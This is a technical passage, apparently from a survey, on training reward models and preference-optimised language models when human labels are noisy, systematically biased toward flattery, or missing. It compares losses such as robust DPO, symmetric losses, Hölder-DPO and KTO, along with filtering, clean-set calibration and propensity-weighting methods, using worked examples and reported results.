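The larger weights make the loss unstable. For a pair with a margin of 5 in favour of the better response, the clean loss is 0.007. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the robust loss is about −10 if the label is right and +15 if it is wrong. The average over many labels is still 0.007, but the average of a small batch can be far from it. The two values differ by $|m|/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the gap is three times as large at a noise rate of 0.4 as at 0.2. Dividing the whole loss by a constant doesn't help, because it reduces the useful signal as much as the random variation.

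The negative weight also leaves the loss with no lower bound. As the margin grows, $\ell(m)$ approaches zero while $-\ell(-m)$ keeps falling, so a model that can distinguish individual pairs can always lower its loss by fitting their labels more strongly. The correction is exact on average over many flips of the same label, but most pairs have only one label, and the model may see it several times. Stopping training early or capping the margins limits this overfitting.

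A third option is to put the flips into the Bradley–Terry model itself and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise-aware}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is right and there are many labels, this loss also recovers the true gap, fitting the recorded 74% with a margin of 2.20. Its value can't exceed $-\log\varepsilon$, which is 1.6 for a noise rate of 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues count it as biased because its expected value differs from the clean loss, but its minimum is still at the true gap.

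### Limiting the pull of a single label

Under the ordinary loss, labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions have the most influence on training, and they are also the most likely to be wrong. Several methods therefore change the shape of the loss instead of correcting for a noise rate.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues give, it is

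$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \big(m - \tfrac12\big)^2.$$

IPO gives each label a bounded target, a margin of one half, and its loss rises again if the model overshoots. When many people vote on a pair and a share $\tilde p$ of the recorded votes favours one response, the best margin is $\tilde p-\tfrac12$. Random flips multiply every such margin by $1-2\varepsilon$, so they don't change how IPO ranks responses, whereas under the logistic loss they shrink large margins most. But IPO gives a 99% win rate only a slightly larger margin than a 90% one. In the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, it would rank B above A even with clean labels. Although the target is bounded, the gradient from each label grows without limit, in proportion to the distance from the target.

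Symmetric losses have the property that $\ell_s(m)+\ell_s(-m)=K$ for some constant $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell_s(m)=\sigma(-m)$, for which the sum is always 1. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, train on preferences with such losses. Their robustness follows in one line:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_s(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell_s(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_s(m)+\varepsilon K.$$

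Uniform flips rescale a symmetric loss and add a constant, so the same model minimises it with and without noise. The developer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$, only that it is below one half. However, the loss discards the strength of a preference, so a response that wins 51% of votes and one that wins 99% both lead to a margin that grows without limit. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward which only ranks all responses correctly still yields a policy better than the starting model, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to the best one. Symmetric losses are also non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution.

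Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to annotators who favour whichever response comes first. If the order is random, this habit affects all kinds of response equally and amounts to uniform noise. The extension fails for another of their examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. This annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better, an error rate far above the limit of one half that the theory assumes, and those pairs can't be identified from the data.

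ROPO uses a sigmoid-based term. According to Nishimori and colleagues, it also filters out suspicious pairs and uses rejection sampling.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want a label's pull to vanish altogether once the model contradicts it strongly enough. Statisticians call this property "redescending". Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the measure of distance between the data and the model that underlies DPO with one that is less sensitive to outliers. For each pair it minimises

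$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hölder}} = \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma} - (1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma},$$

where a constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly the pull fades. With the team's default of $\gamma=2$, this is $2\sigma(m)^3-3\sigma(m)^2$. Adding its values at $m$ and $-m$ always gives −1, so in its standard setting Hölder-DPO is itself a symmetric loss.

The table below gives the pull of one label under each loss, meaning how fast the loss falls as the margin grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred. The losses have different scales, so only values in the same row are comparable.

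| Loss ($\varepsilon = 0.2$ where needed) | Model strongly contradicts the label ($m=-5$) | Model is undecided ($m=0$) | Model strongly agrees ($m=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| IPO | 11 | 1 | −9 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Hölder-DPO ($\gamma=2$) | 0.0003 | 0.38 | 0.0003 |

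When a label is wrong, robust DPO pushes the model hardest in the wrong direction and relies on the correct labels to outweigh that push. The last two losses give almost no weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, which helps only if the model is right. In DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and all labels count equally at first. The pattern that dominates early training then determines which labels count later. If that pattern is a preference for flattery, the loss eventually gives almost no weight to the correct labels.

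Distributionally robust DPO, or Dr. DPO, achieves a milder version of this by reweighting pairs against each other. Fujisawa and colleagues give its objective as

$$-\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

Its gradient is a weighted average of the pairs' ordinary DPO gradients, with weights proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$. With $\beta'=1$, a pair whose label has a 90% probability under the model gets nine times the weight of a pair whose label has a 10% probability. As $\beta'$ grows, the weights become more equal and the method approaches ordinary DPO. The method requires choosing $\beta'$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

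### Learning from likes without pairs

All the losses so far need two responses to the same prompt. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which we met earlier as a way to train on praise and complaints, needs only one. It compares the response's change in log-probability, $h(x,y)$, with a baseline $z_0$, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from its starting point overall. With $t=\beta\,(h(x,y)-z_0)$, the loss is

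$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_+\,\sigma(-t) & \text{if the response has a like,}\\ \lambda_-\,\sigma(t) & \text{if it has a dislike.}\end{cases}$$

The developer chooses the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$. Both branches are sigmoid losses, so a label that the model confidently contradicts contributes little to the gradient. If the two weights are equal, random errors that affect good and bad responses at the same rate only rescale the loss.

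Errors in likes affect good and bad responses unequally, because almost no satisfied users leave a like. If a developer counts every missing like as a dislike, and a share $q$ of users likes a response, training on average raises that response's probability when $\lambda_+\,q > \lambda_-\,(1-q)$ and lowers it otherwise. With equal weights, training raises only responses liked by more than half of their readers. In the cover-letter example, the candid answer has a like rate of 0.3% and the warm one 0.5%, so training would lower the probability of both. Making $\lambda_+$ about 250 times as large as $\lambda_-$ reduces the threshold to 0.4%, so training raises the warm answer and lowers the candid one. Changing the weights moves the threshold, but it can't correct the ranking when the worse response gets a higher share of likes.

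### When the assumed noise rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the noise rate, and the corrections differ in how they respond to a bad guess. If a share $\tilde p$ of the recorded votes favours a response and the developer assumes a noise rate $e$, robust DPO fits a preference of

$$\frac{\tilde p - e}{1-2e}.$$

The table applies this to the pair with a true preference of 90%, a true gap of 2.20 and an actual noise rate of 20%.

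| Assumed noise rate | Gap with label smoothing | Gap with robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 0.39 | No finite value |

If the assumed rate of wrong labels is too low, some of the shrinkage remains. Guessing too high is more dangerous, because once the assumed rate reaches 26%, the formula gives a preference of 100% and the gap has no upper limit. With clean labels, an assumed rate of 10% is enough to cause this for the same pair. Label smoothing never fails this way, though its result moves further from the truth as the assumed rate rises.

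In a simulation in Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, correcting for wrong labels made estimates less accurate when there were none. They generated preferences from a known linear rule and measured how far each method's estimate was from it. With no labels flipped, the relative error was 0.16 for ordinary DPO, 0.31 for the noise-aware likelihood and 0.45 for robust DPO.

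One way to choose the rate is to try several values and compare the models' accuracy on held-out labels. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with a small GPT-2 model and got the best results with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the lowest value they tried. Like any test on noisy labels, this comparison is fair on average only if the errors are random.

A second approach compares repeated labels. If two people label the same clear-cut pair and each errs independently at rate $\varepsilon$, they disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so a disagreement rate of 32% implies a noise rate of 20%. Differences in taste raise this estimate, and a bias that both people share doesn't show up in it.

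Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the share of flipped labels from the trained model. They reason that if the loss ignores flipped labels, the model fits only the clean data, so the share it leaves unfitted should match the share of flipped labels. This assumes that a good model gives flipped labels almost no probability, which isn't true of close comparisons. In tests with movie reviews, the estimates were accurate up to 20% flips and then levelled off. They also depended on $\gamma$. With 40% of the labels flipped, the estimate was 24% for $\gamma=2$, 41% for $\gamma=6$ and 44% for $\gamma=8$, and a developer who doesn't know the true rate has no obvious way to choose $\gamma$.

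Fujisawa and colleagues' method, Hölder-DPO, gives a noise rate of about 25% for the original HH-RLHF labels. Other estimates for the same dataset are 10% from tuning and 39% from Cleanlab. As in the rejudged sample described earlier, some of the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged had no good answer, because both responses supplied information that a model should refuse to give.

### Results with artificial flips

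In one of the most direct comparisons of these losses, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They gave label smoothing and robust DPO the true flip rate. They then used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

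| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered part of the lost performance. Smoothing made results worse at every noise rate, as we might expect, since it shrinks the gap a second time. The last two methods, one of which is the team's own RW-DPO, reweight or reverse the labels of individual pairs. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so some of their advantage must come from something other than undoing the artificial flips, such as correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or training more gently.

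In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, smoothing beat the ordinary loss when training a reward model, but not when training the policy directly. They trained GPT-2 models to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the reviews from 0 to 1 with a sentiment classifier. When the loss trained the policy directly, smoothing scored 0.83, IPO 0.82, ordinary DPO 0.88 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When the loss trained a reward model for PPO, smoothing scored 0.87, the ordinary loss 0.78 and the unbiased correction 0.94. Smoothing may help more with PPO because PPO relies on the reward model's scores for new responses, where overconfidence is most harmful, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

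Such results vary a lot between research groups. Fujisawa and colleagues used almost the same movie-review task as Chowdhury and colleagues, with the same starting model, classifier and number of training pairs. They found that Hölder-DPO beat robust DPO at every noise rate. Yet with 40% of the labels flipped, Hölder-DPO scored 0.94, below the 0.99 that Chowdhury and colleagues had reported for robust DPO. Differences in training settings apparently mattered as much as the choice of loss.

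Fujisawa and colleagues also trained larger models on multilingual conversations from the OASST1 dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Loss | Ministral, 8 billion parameters | NeMo, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
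| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Here robust DPO was no better than ordinary DPO, at a noise rate where its large opposing weights make it least stable.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared more methods on more datasets, and the rankings changed from one dataset to the next. The figures below are average win rates for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against ordinary DPO trained on the same labels, including the same flips. Nectar and ORPO-mix are preference datasets that the team considers fairly clean.

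| Training data | Dr. DPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, unaltered | 46.2% | 25.9% | 50.0% |
| Nectar, 20% flips | 51.8% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar, 30% flips | 54.3% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| ORPO-mix, unaltered | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flips | 50.6% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flips | 51.9% | 68.7% | 69.5% |

ROPO was among the best methods when 30% of the labels were flipped. On unaltered data, its results against DPO varied: it lost about three quarters of comparisons on Nectar but won 59.6% on UltraFeedback, averaged across three models. A developer who adopts a robust loss without knowing how noisy the data are could end up with a much worse model than DPO would produce. A version of KTO for paired data was also inconsistent. On UltraFeedback prompts, it won 56% of comparisons with DPO starting from Phi-2, but only 48% and 50% starting from two Qwen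 models.

Cho and colleagues also report that a baseline they call rDPO did very well on one dataset. But the paper they cite for rDPO is about correcting length bias, so those results may not be for the robust DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues.

### Real disagreement and systematic errors

Tests with labels that people got wrong or disagreed about are rarer and show smaller gains. When Cho and colleagues trained models on the original HH-RLHF labels, ROPO won 53.1% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and PLC-DPO won 56.5%. Both had won about 69% or more with 30% of the labels flipped artificially. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF and measured how much its win rate against the dataset's preferred answers improved over the starting model's. The improvement was 51% with robust DPO, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with smoothing. No one knows which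 labels in this dataset are wrong, so these results can't show whether the methods corrected errors or improved training in some other way.

PLC-DPO gives each pair a weight for being a tie. In their one direct check against human disagreement, Cho and colleagues computed this weight for pairs from MultiPref. The average was 0.081 when the annotators agreed, 0.090 when they were split and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. The weight rose as expected, but only slightly, and the check didn't measure whether the trained model gave better answers.

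Random flips are also the easiest errors for these losses to handle. Luo and colleagues' simulation included a harder case, in which flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the direction each method learned and the true direction, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9° | 9° |
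| DPO | 22° | 34° |
| Robust DPO | 22° | 34° |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 21° | 33° |
| PLC-DPO | 22° | 33° |
| RW-DPO | 22° | 32° |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO in either column, because a constant correction mostly changes the size of the estimate, not its direction. When label flips depended on a feature, the best method removed little of the additional error.

Likes and votes contain errors of this second kind, and correcting for an average noise rate can make them worse. In the earlier example, 60% of the labels on pairs of flattering and candid answers wrongly favour the flattering one, but the noise rate across all pairs is only 10.5%. A developer who measured that overall rate exactly and used it for every pair would be using far too low a rate for the flattering and candid pairs.

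| Loss | Fitted preference for the candid answer | Score gap in favour of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 42% | 0.32 |
| Ordinary loss | 40% | 0.41 |
| Robust DPO | 37% | 0.52 |
| Symmetric loss | Approaches 0% | Grows without limit |

When most voters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, robust DPO treats the minority's votes as partly noise and so strengthens the majority's mistake. A symmetric loss goes further and trains the model to prefer the flattering answer with certainty, even if only 60% of votes favor it. Smoothing was the weakest method in most of the tests with random label flips. It does the least harm here, but it still ranks the flattering answer first.

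*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single noise rate with one that varies from example to example. In principle, a loss with error rates set to 60% on flattering pairs and 5% on the rest would recover the right ranking. But as Luo and colleagues point out, the method is reliable only if its model of the flip probabilities is correct, and that can't be checked from the recorded votes alone. A 60% vote for flattering answers could mean that users wrongly favour them or that those answers are better, and the explanations fit the data equally well.

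## How can wrong or missing labels be detected and corrected?

A developer has to compare a label with something else to detect that it is wrong, such as a model's prediction, the labels on similar responses, a second person's judgment or a small set of trusted labels. To correct for missing labels, the developer has to estimate how likely users were to react at all. All of these methods depend on assumptions about how the errors arose, and most of those assumptions are false when many users like flattery.

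### Filtering by loss or by agreement

A reward model usually learns shared patterns before it memorises individual wrong labels, so those labels tend to have a high loss early in training. A developer can drop the examples with the highest losses, but a model that selects its own training data may reinforce its early mistakes. Co-teaching, a method from image classification, is designed to avoid this by training two networks together. Each network picks the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on. Because the two networks start from different random weights, they make partly different mistakes.

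*CleanRM* points out that such filters can discard labels that are correct but hard to predict. Suppose 10% of a developer's 1,000 comparisons have wrong labels. The reward model gives the better response a 95% chance of winning in each of the 900 easy comparisons, but only a 30% chance in each of the 100 hard ones.

| Comparisons | Number | Loss on each |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, wrong label | 90 | 3.00 |
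| Hard, correct label | 90 | 1.20 |
| Hard, wrong label | 10 | 0.36 |
| Easy, correct label | 810 | 0.05 |

Dropping the 100 comparisons with the highest loss works well because it removes 90 wrong labels and only 10 correct ones. But a developer who overestimates the noise and drops 180 will remove every correct label on the hard comparisons and keep every wrong label on them.

Systematic errors cause the same problem even when the developer knows the noise rate. If 60% of labels wrongly favour flattering answers over candid ones, a model that has learned this pattern has a loss of 0.51 on the wrong labels and 0.92 on the correct ones. The filter drops the labels with the highest loss first, so it removes correct labels before wrong ones.

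A developer can also check whether several models agree with a label, rather than relying on one model's loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked preference pairs by how strongly a group of reward models favoured the recorded winner. The 20% of pairs with the weakest support made a reward model noticeably less accurate, and reversing their labels improved it. Reversing suspect labels is riskier than dropping them, because any label that was right becomes wrong. If 70% of the suspect labels are wrong, reversing them all leaves 30% wrong, but if only 30% are wrong, it leaves 70% wrong. Models trained on the same votes also tend to share systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

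### Comparing labels on similar responses

Pan and colleagues look for labels that clash with what the model predicts for similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. On one side are $N$ recorded examples, each consisting of a prompt, a response and a label $s_i$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. On the other side are the same prompts and responses with the reward model's current predictions $\hat s_j$. Matching example $i$ with prediction $j$ costs

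$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(s_i,\hat s_j).$$

Here $z_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, taken from a language model kept fixed during training, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss. A match has a low penalty if the two texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every example, including those with wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the total weight. It chooses the weights $T_{ij}$ that minimise the cost $\sum_{ij}T_{ij}C_{ij}$, subject to the weights adding up to $\kappa$ and no example or prediction receiving more than $1/N$ in total. The reward model then takes one training step on the loss $\sum_{ij}T_{ij}\,\ell(s_i,\hat s_j)$, and the process repeats with the new predictions.

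Suppose four of five nearly identical answers are labelled good and one is labelled bad, and a model gives each an 80% chance of being good. Matching a good label adds a loss of 0.22, and matching the bad one adds 1.61. With $\kappa=0.8$, the plan with the lowest total loss leaves out the bad label, so that label has no effect on that training step.

Pan and colleagues found that the best $\kappa$ is about one minus the noise rate, so a developer still needs to know roughly how noisy the labels are. To test the method, they flipped training labels in three preference datasets and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

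| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE, the best earlier method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM without text similarity | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving out labels that are hard to match. Without the text-similarity term, SelectiveRM performs about as well as ILDE, which softens the labels instead of dropping examples. The benefits were smaller for policies trained with the reward models. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.745 on the safety test HarmBench with SelectiveRM, compared with 0.727 after ordinary training.

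The method assumes that correct labels fit their surroundings better than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. If three of five similar flattering answers are wrongly labelled good and the other two are correctly labelled bad, a plan with $\kappa=0.6$ will probably keep the three wrong labels.

### Calibrating with a small clean set

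CleanRM, published in October 2026, uses a few trusted labels to find out where the others go wrong. A small network estimates two error rates for each example, $\rho_+(x)$ for good responses labelled bad and $\rho_-(x)$ for bad responses labelled good. CleanRM then converts each recorded label $s$ into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat s^{*} = \frac{s-\rho_-(x)}{1-\rho_+(x)-\rho_-(x)}.$$

If 20% of truly good responses are labeled bad and 10% of truly bad responses are labeled good, a good label becomes 1.29 and a bad label becomes −0.14. These values are meaningful only when averaged. A truly good response is labeled good 80% of the time, so its average is $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$, and the same calculation for a truly bad response gives 0.

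To train the network that estimates the error rates, CleanRM compares the converted labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, again taking into account how similar the texts are. It adjusts the rates to make the two sets match more closely. Suppose 70% of flattering answers are labelled good, but a careful check of a sample finds that only 40% are good. The network can close this gap by estimating that half of the bad flattering answers were labelled good.

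Other rates would fit these averages too. A $\rho_-$ of 0.5 with no errors on good answers gives 40%, and so does a $\rho_-$ of 0.57 with a $\rho_+$ of 0.1. To prove that the method finds the true rates, the team has to assume that similar clean examples include both good and bad responses, and that the method matches each kind correctly. This ambiguity does little harm when training the reward model, because both pairs of rates give the same average target.

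In the second stage, CleanRM trains the reward model with a corrected loss. Let $\ell_1$ be the loss if the true label is good and $\ell_0$ the loss if it is bad. The argument that produced robust DPO now gives two formulas, one for each recorded label:

$$\tilde\ell(1)=\frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell_1-\rho_+\,\ell_0}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-},\qquad \tilde\ell(0)=\frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell_0-\rho_-\,\ell_1}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

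If both rates equal $\varepsilon$ for every example, the correction uses the same weights as robust DPO. It is exact on average if the rates are correct and add up to less than 1.

The team reserved 5% of each dataset as clean labels and flipped some of the rest, with flip rates that varied from example to example according to another reward model's predictions. These are the resulting values of $R^2$:

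| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the individual error rates with a single rate removed most of the benefit. MW-Net uses clean labels to weight each noisy example, but it reached only 0.062 on HelpSteer, far below SelectiveRM, which uses no clean labels. In policy training, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.794 on HarmBench with CleanRM's rewards, 0.749 with TrainRef's and 0.665 after ordinary training.

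The team reports no result for training on the clean labels alone. That comparison is important because all the methods trained a small network on top of a language model that had already been trained as a reward model, so a few thousand clean labels might have been enough to do well without any noisy ones. The clean labels also came from the same dataset as the noisy ones, whereas a company's expert reviewers may see different prompts than its users do.

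On UltraFeedback, performance levelled off once CleanRM had about 60% of the reserved labels, or 3% of the training data. How many labels a developer needs depends on how rare the affected responses are. If one response in ten is flattering, a clean set of 500 responses will contain about 50 flattering ones. If 40% of those are good, the estimate of that share will have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to show that a recorded share of 70% is too high. If only one response in 200 is affected, the clean set will contain just two or three examples.

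### Repeated judgments and reliable annotators

When several people judge the same responses, a developer can estimate how reliable each person is without any clean labels. Suppose annotator $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, and the annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $A_{ij}$ is their rate of agreement, then

$$2A_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

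Two annotators give us one equation with two unknowns, but three annotators give us three equations with three unknowns. The solution for the first annotator is

$$2a_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}.$$

Suppose the first two annotators agree on 74% of responses, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The formula gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% fit equally well, so we also have to assume that most annotators do better than chance.

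We can use these accuracies to weight the votes. If good and bad responses are equally common, the right weight is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is correct, which here is 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. When the first annotator disagrees with the other two, the weighted vote gives the first annotator's label, which is correct in 60% of such cases, while a majority vote gives the other label. The Dawid–Skene model extends this idea to many annotators and to separate error rates for good and bad responses. It alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each annotator's reliability.

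The method fails when annotators share a bias. If two annotators always choose the flattering answer over the candid one, and a third correctly chooses the candid one 90% of the time, the first two agree on every pair and each agrees with the third on 10% of pairs. The estimated error rates on these pairs are then 0% for the first two annotators and 90% for the third.

In a private chat, usually only one person sees each response, so a developer can't measure a user's reliability by comparing their likes with other people's. A user who likes 60% of responses may be a careful judge whose chatbot gives good answers 60% of the time, or may tap the button at random 60% of the time. Comparing the user's likes with a reward model's predictions helps only if the model hasn't learned only the errors of similar users. On forums, many people vote on the same comment, but public datasets usually contain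 only the totals, and the votes aren't independent because of herding. To measure reliability, a developer can show a small set of responses to several people.

### Weighting votes by how likely they were

A response may have no like because it was bad, because the user never read it, or because the user liked it but didn't tap anything. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with recommendations, where users don't necessarily dislike the items they don't click. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to feedback from situations where feedback is rare.

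Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 factual answers and 10,000 casual replies. Users are satisfied with 70% of each, but satisfied users tap the like button more often after a factual answer.

| | Factual answers | Casual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Chance that a satisfied user taps like | 5% | 0.5% |
| Likes | 350 | 35 |
| Likes divided by that chance | 7,000 | 7,000 |

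A reward model trained to treat every missing like as a bad label will predict that factual answers are ten times as likely to be good as casual replies. Dividing each like by its propensity, the probability that a good response of that type gets a like, removes this difference because a like then counts 20 times for a factual answer and 200 times for a casual reply.

When users can vote both up and down, the weighted loss over $N$ responses is

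$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i\,\text{with a vote}}\frac{\ell(s_i,\hat s_i)}{e_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the propensity of response $i$. A response appears in the sum with probability $e_i$ and then counts $1/e_i$ times, so on average it counts once. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) gives two conditions for this to work: the propensities must be correct, and none of them may be zero.

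With likes alone, we can treat a missing like as a wrong label and use CleanRM's corrected loss. If a satisfied user taps the button with probability $e$ and a dissatisfied user never does, then $\rho_+=1-e$ and $\rho_-=0$. The two formulas become

$$\tilde\ell(1)=\frac{1}{e}\,\ell_1-\Big(\frac1e-1\Big)\ell_0,\qquad \tilde\ell(0)=\ell_0.$$

For the casual replies, the 35 likes add 7,000 to the weight on $\ell_1$ and subtract 6,965 from the weight on $\ell_0$. The other 9,965 replies each add 1 to the weight on $\ell_0$, bringing it to 3,000. The loss is therefore the same as if 7,000 users had reported being satisfied and 3,000 had reported being dissatisfied.

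Large weights make the estimates unstable. The number of likes on the casual replies would typically vary by about six between samples, which would shift the estimated share of satisfied users by 12 percentage points. The estimate for factual answers would typically shift by less than 4 points. Developers often cap the weights to reduce this variation, but the cap brings back some of the bias. With a maximum weight of 50, the estimate for casual replies would fall from 70% to 17.5%.

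These methods developed largely in web search, where a result's position affects clicks much as it affects votes on a forum. One early approach assumed that a user reads down the page and clicks on a relevant result, so the user must have seen and rejected any results above it. Later researchers separately estimated how likely users were to look at each position, for instance by swapping results at random. If people look at the first result 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time, a click on the fifth should count three times as much as a click on the first.

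A chatbot developer usually has no list of items to reorder, but can choose at random when to ask for a rating, and so knows the chance that a user is asked. The developer still has to estimate the chance that the user answers.

### CausalRM

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, apply these ideas to reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. They deal with wrong labels and selection bias together. For wrong labels, they model how errors arise and build a loss that is provably equivalent to the loss on error-free labels. For selection bias, they weight each example using the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. In outline, a loss that combines the two corrections is

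$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i\,\text{with feedback}}\frac{\tilde\ell(s_i)}{e_i},$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is a corrected loss like the one in CleanRM. A mistake in either the error rates or the propensities makes the result biased. The team reports that policies trained with CausalRM's rewards improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and by 32.7% on HarmBench, both of which test safety.

CausalRM starts from the premise that people tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. This makes their propensity to vote hard to estimate, because it depends on the opinion the developer is trying to measure. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a response, and that 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users vote. Upvotes then come from 1.4% of all users and downvotes from 3%, so only 32% of the votes are positive. Overall, 4.4% of users vote, but dividing every vote by 4.4% leaves the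 positive share at 32%. To recover the true 70%, the developer would have to divide upvotes by 2% and downvotes by 10%. The developer can't calculate those two rates from the votes alone, but could estimate them by surveying a random sample of users.

### Learning from copies without negative feedback

Many signals have no negative version. For example, a user can copy an answer, but there is no button for choosing not to copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, ImplicitRM, which sorts users' experiences into four groups.

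| | User is inclined to copy | User isn't inclined to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copy | No copy |
| Dissatisfied | No copy | No copy |

One small network estimates the chance $q$ that the user is satisfied, and another estimates the chance $e$ that the user is inclined to copy. If the two are independent for a given response, the chance that a user who didn't copy was nevertheless satisfied is

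$$P(\text{satisfied}\mid\text{no copy})=\frac{q(1-e)}{1-qe}.$$

If $q=0.7$ and users copy 90% of the answers they are satisfied with, a missing copy lowers the chance of satisfaction from 70% to 19%. If they copy only 5%, the chance falls only to 69%, so a missing copy gives almost no information about satisfaction. ImplicitRM trains both networks on these probabilities as soft labels, then recalculates them.

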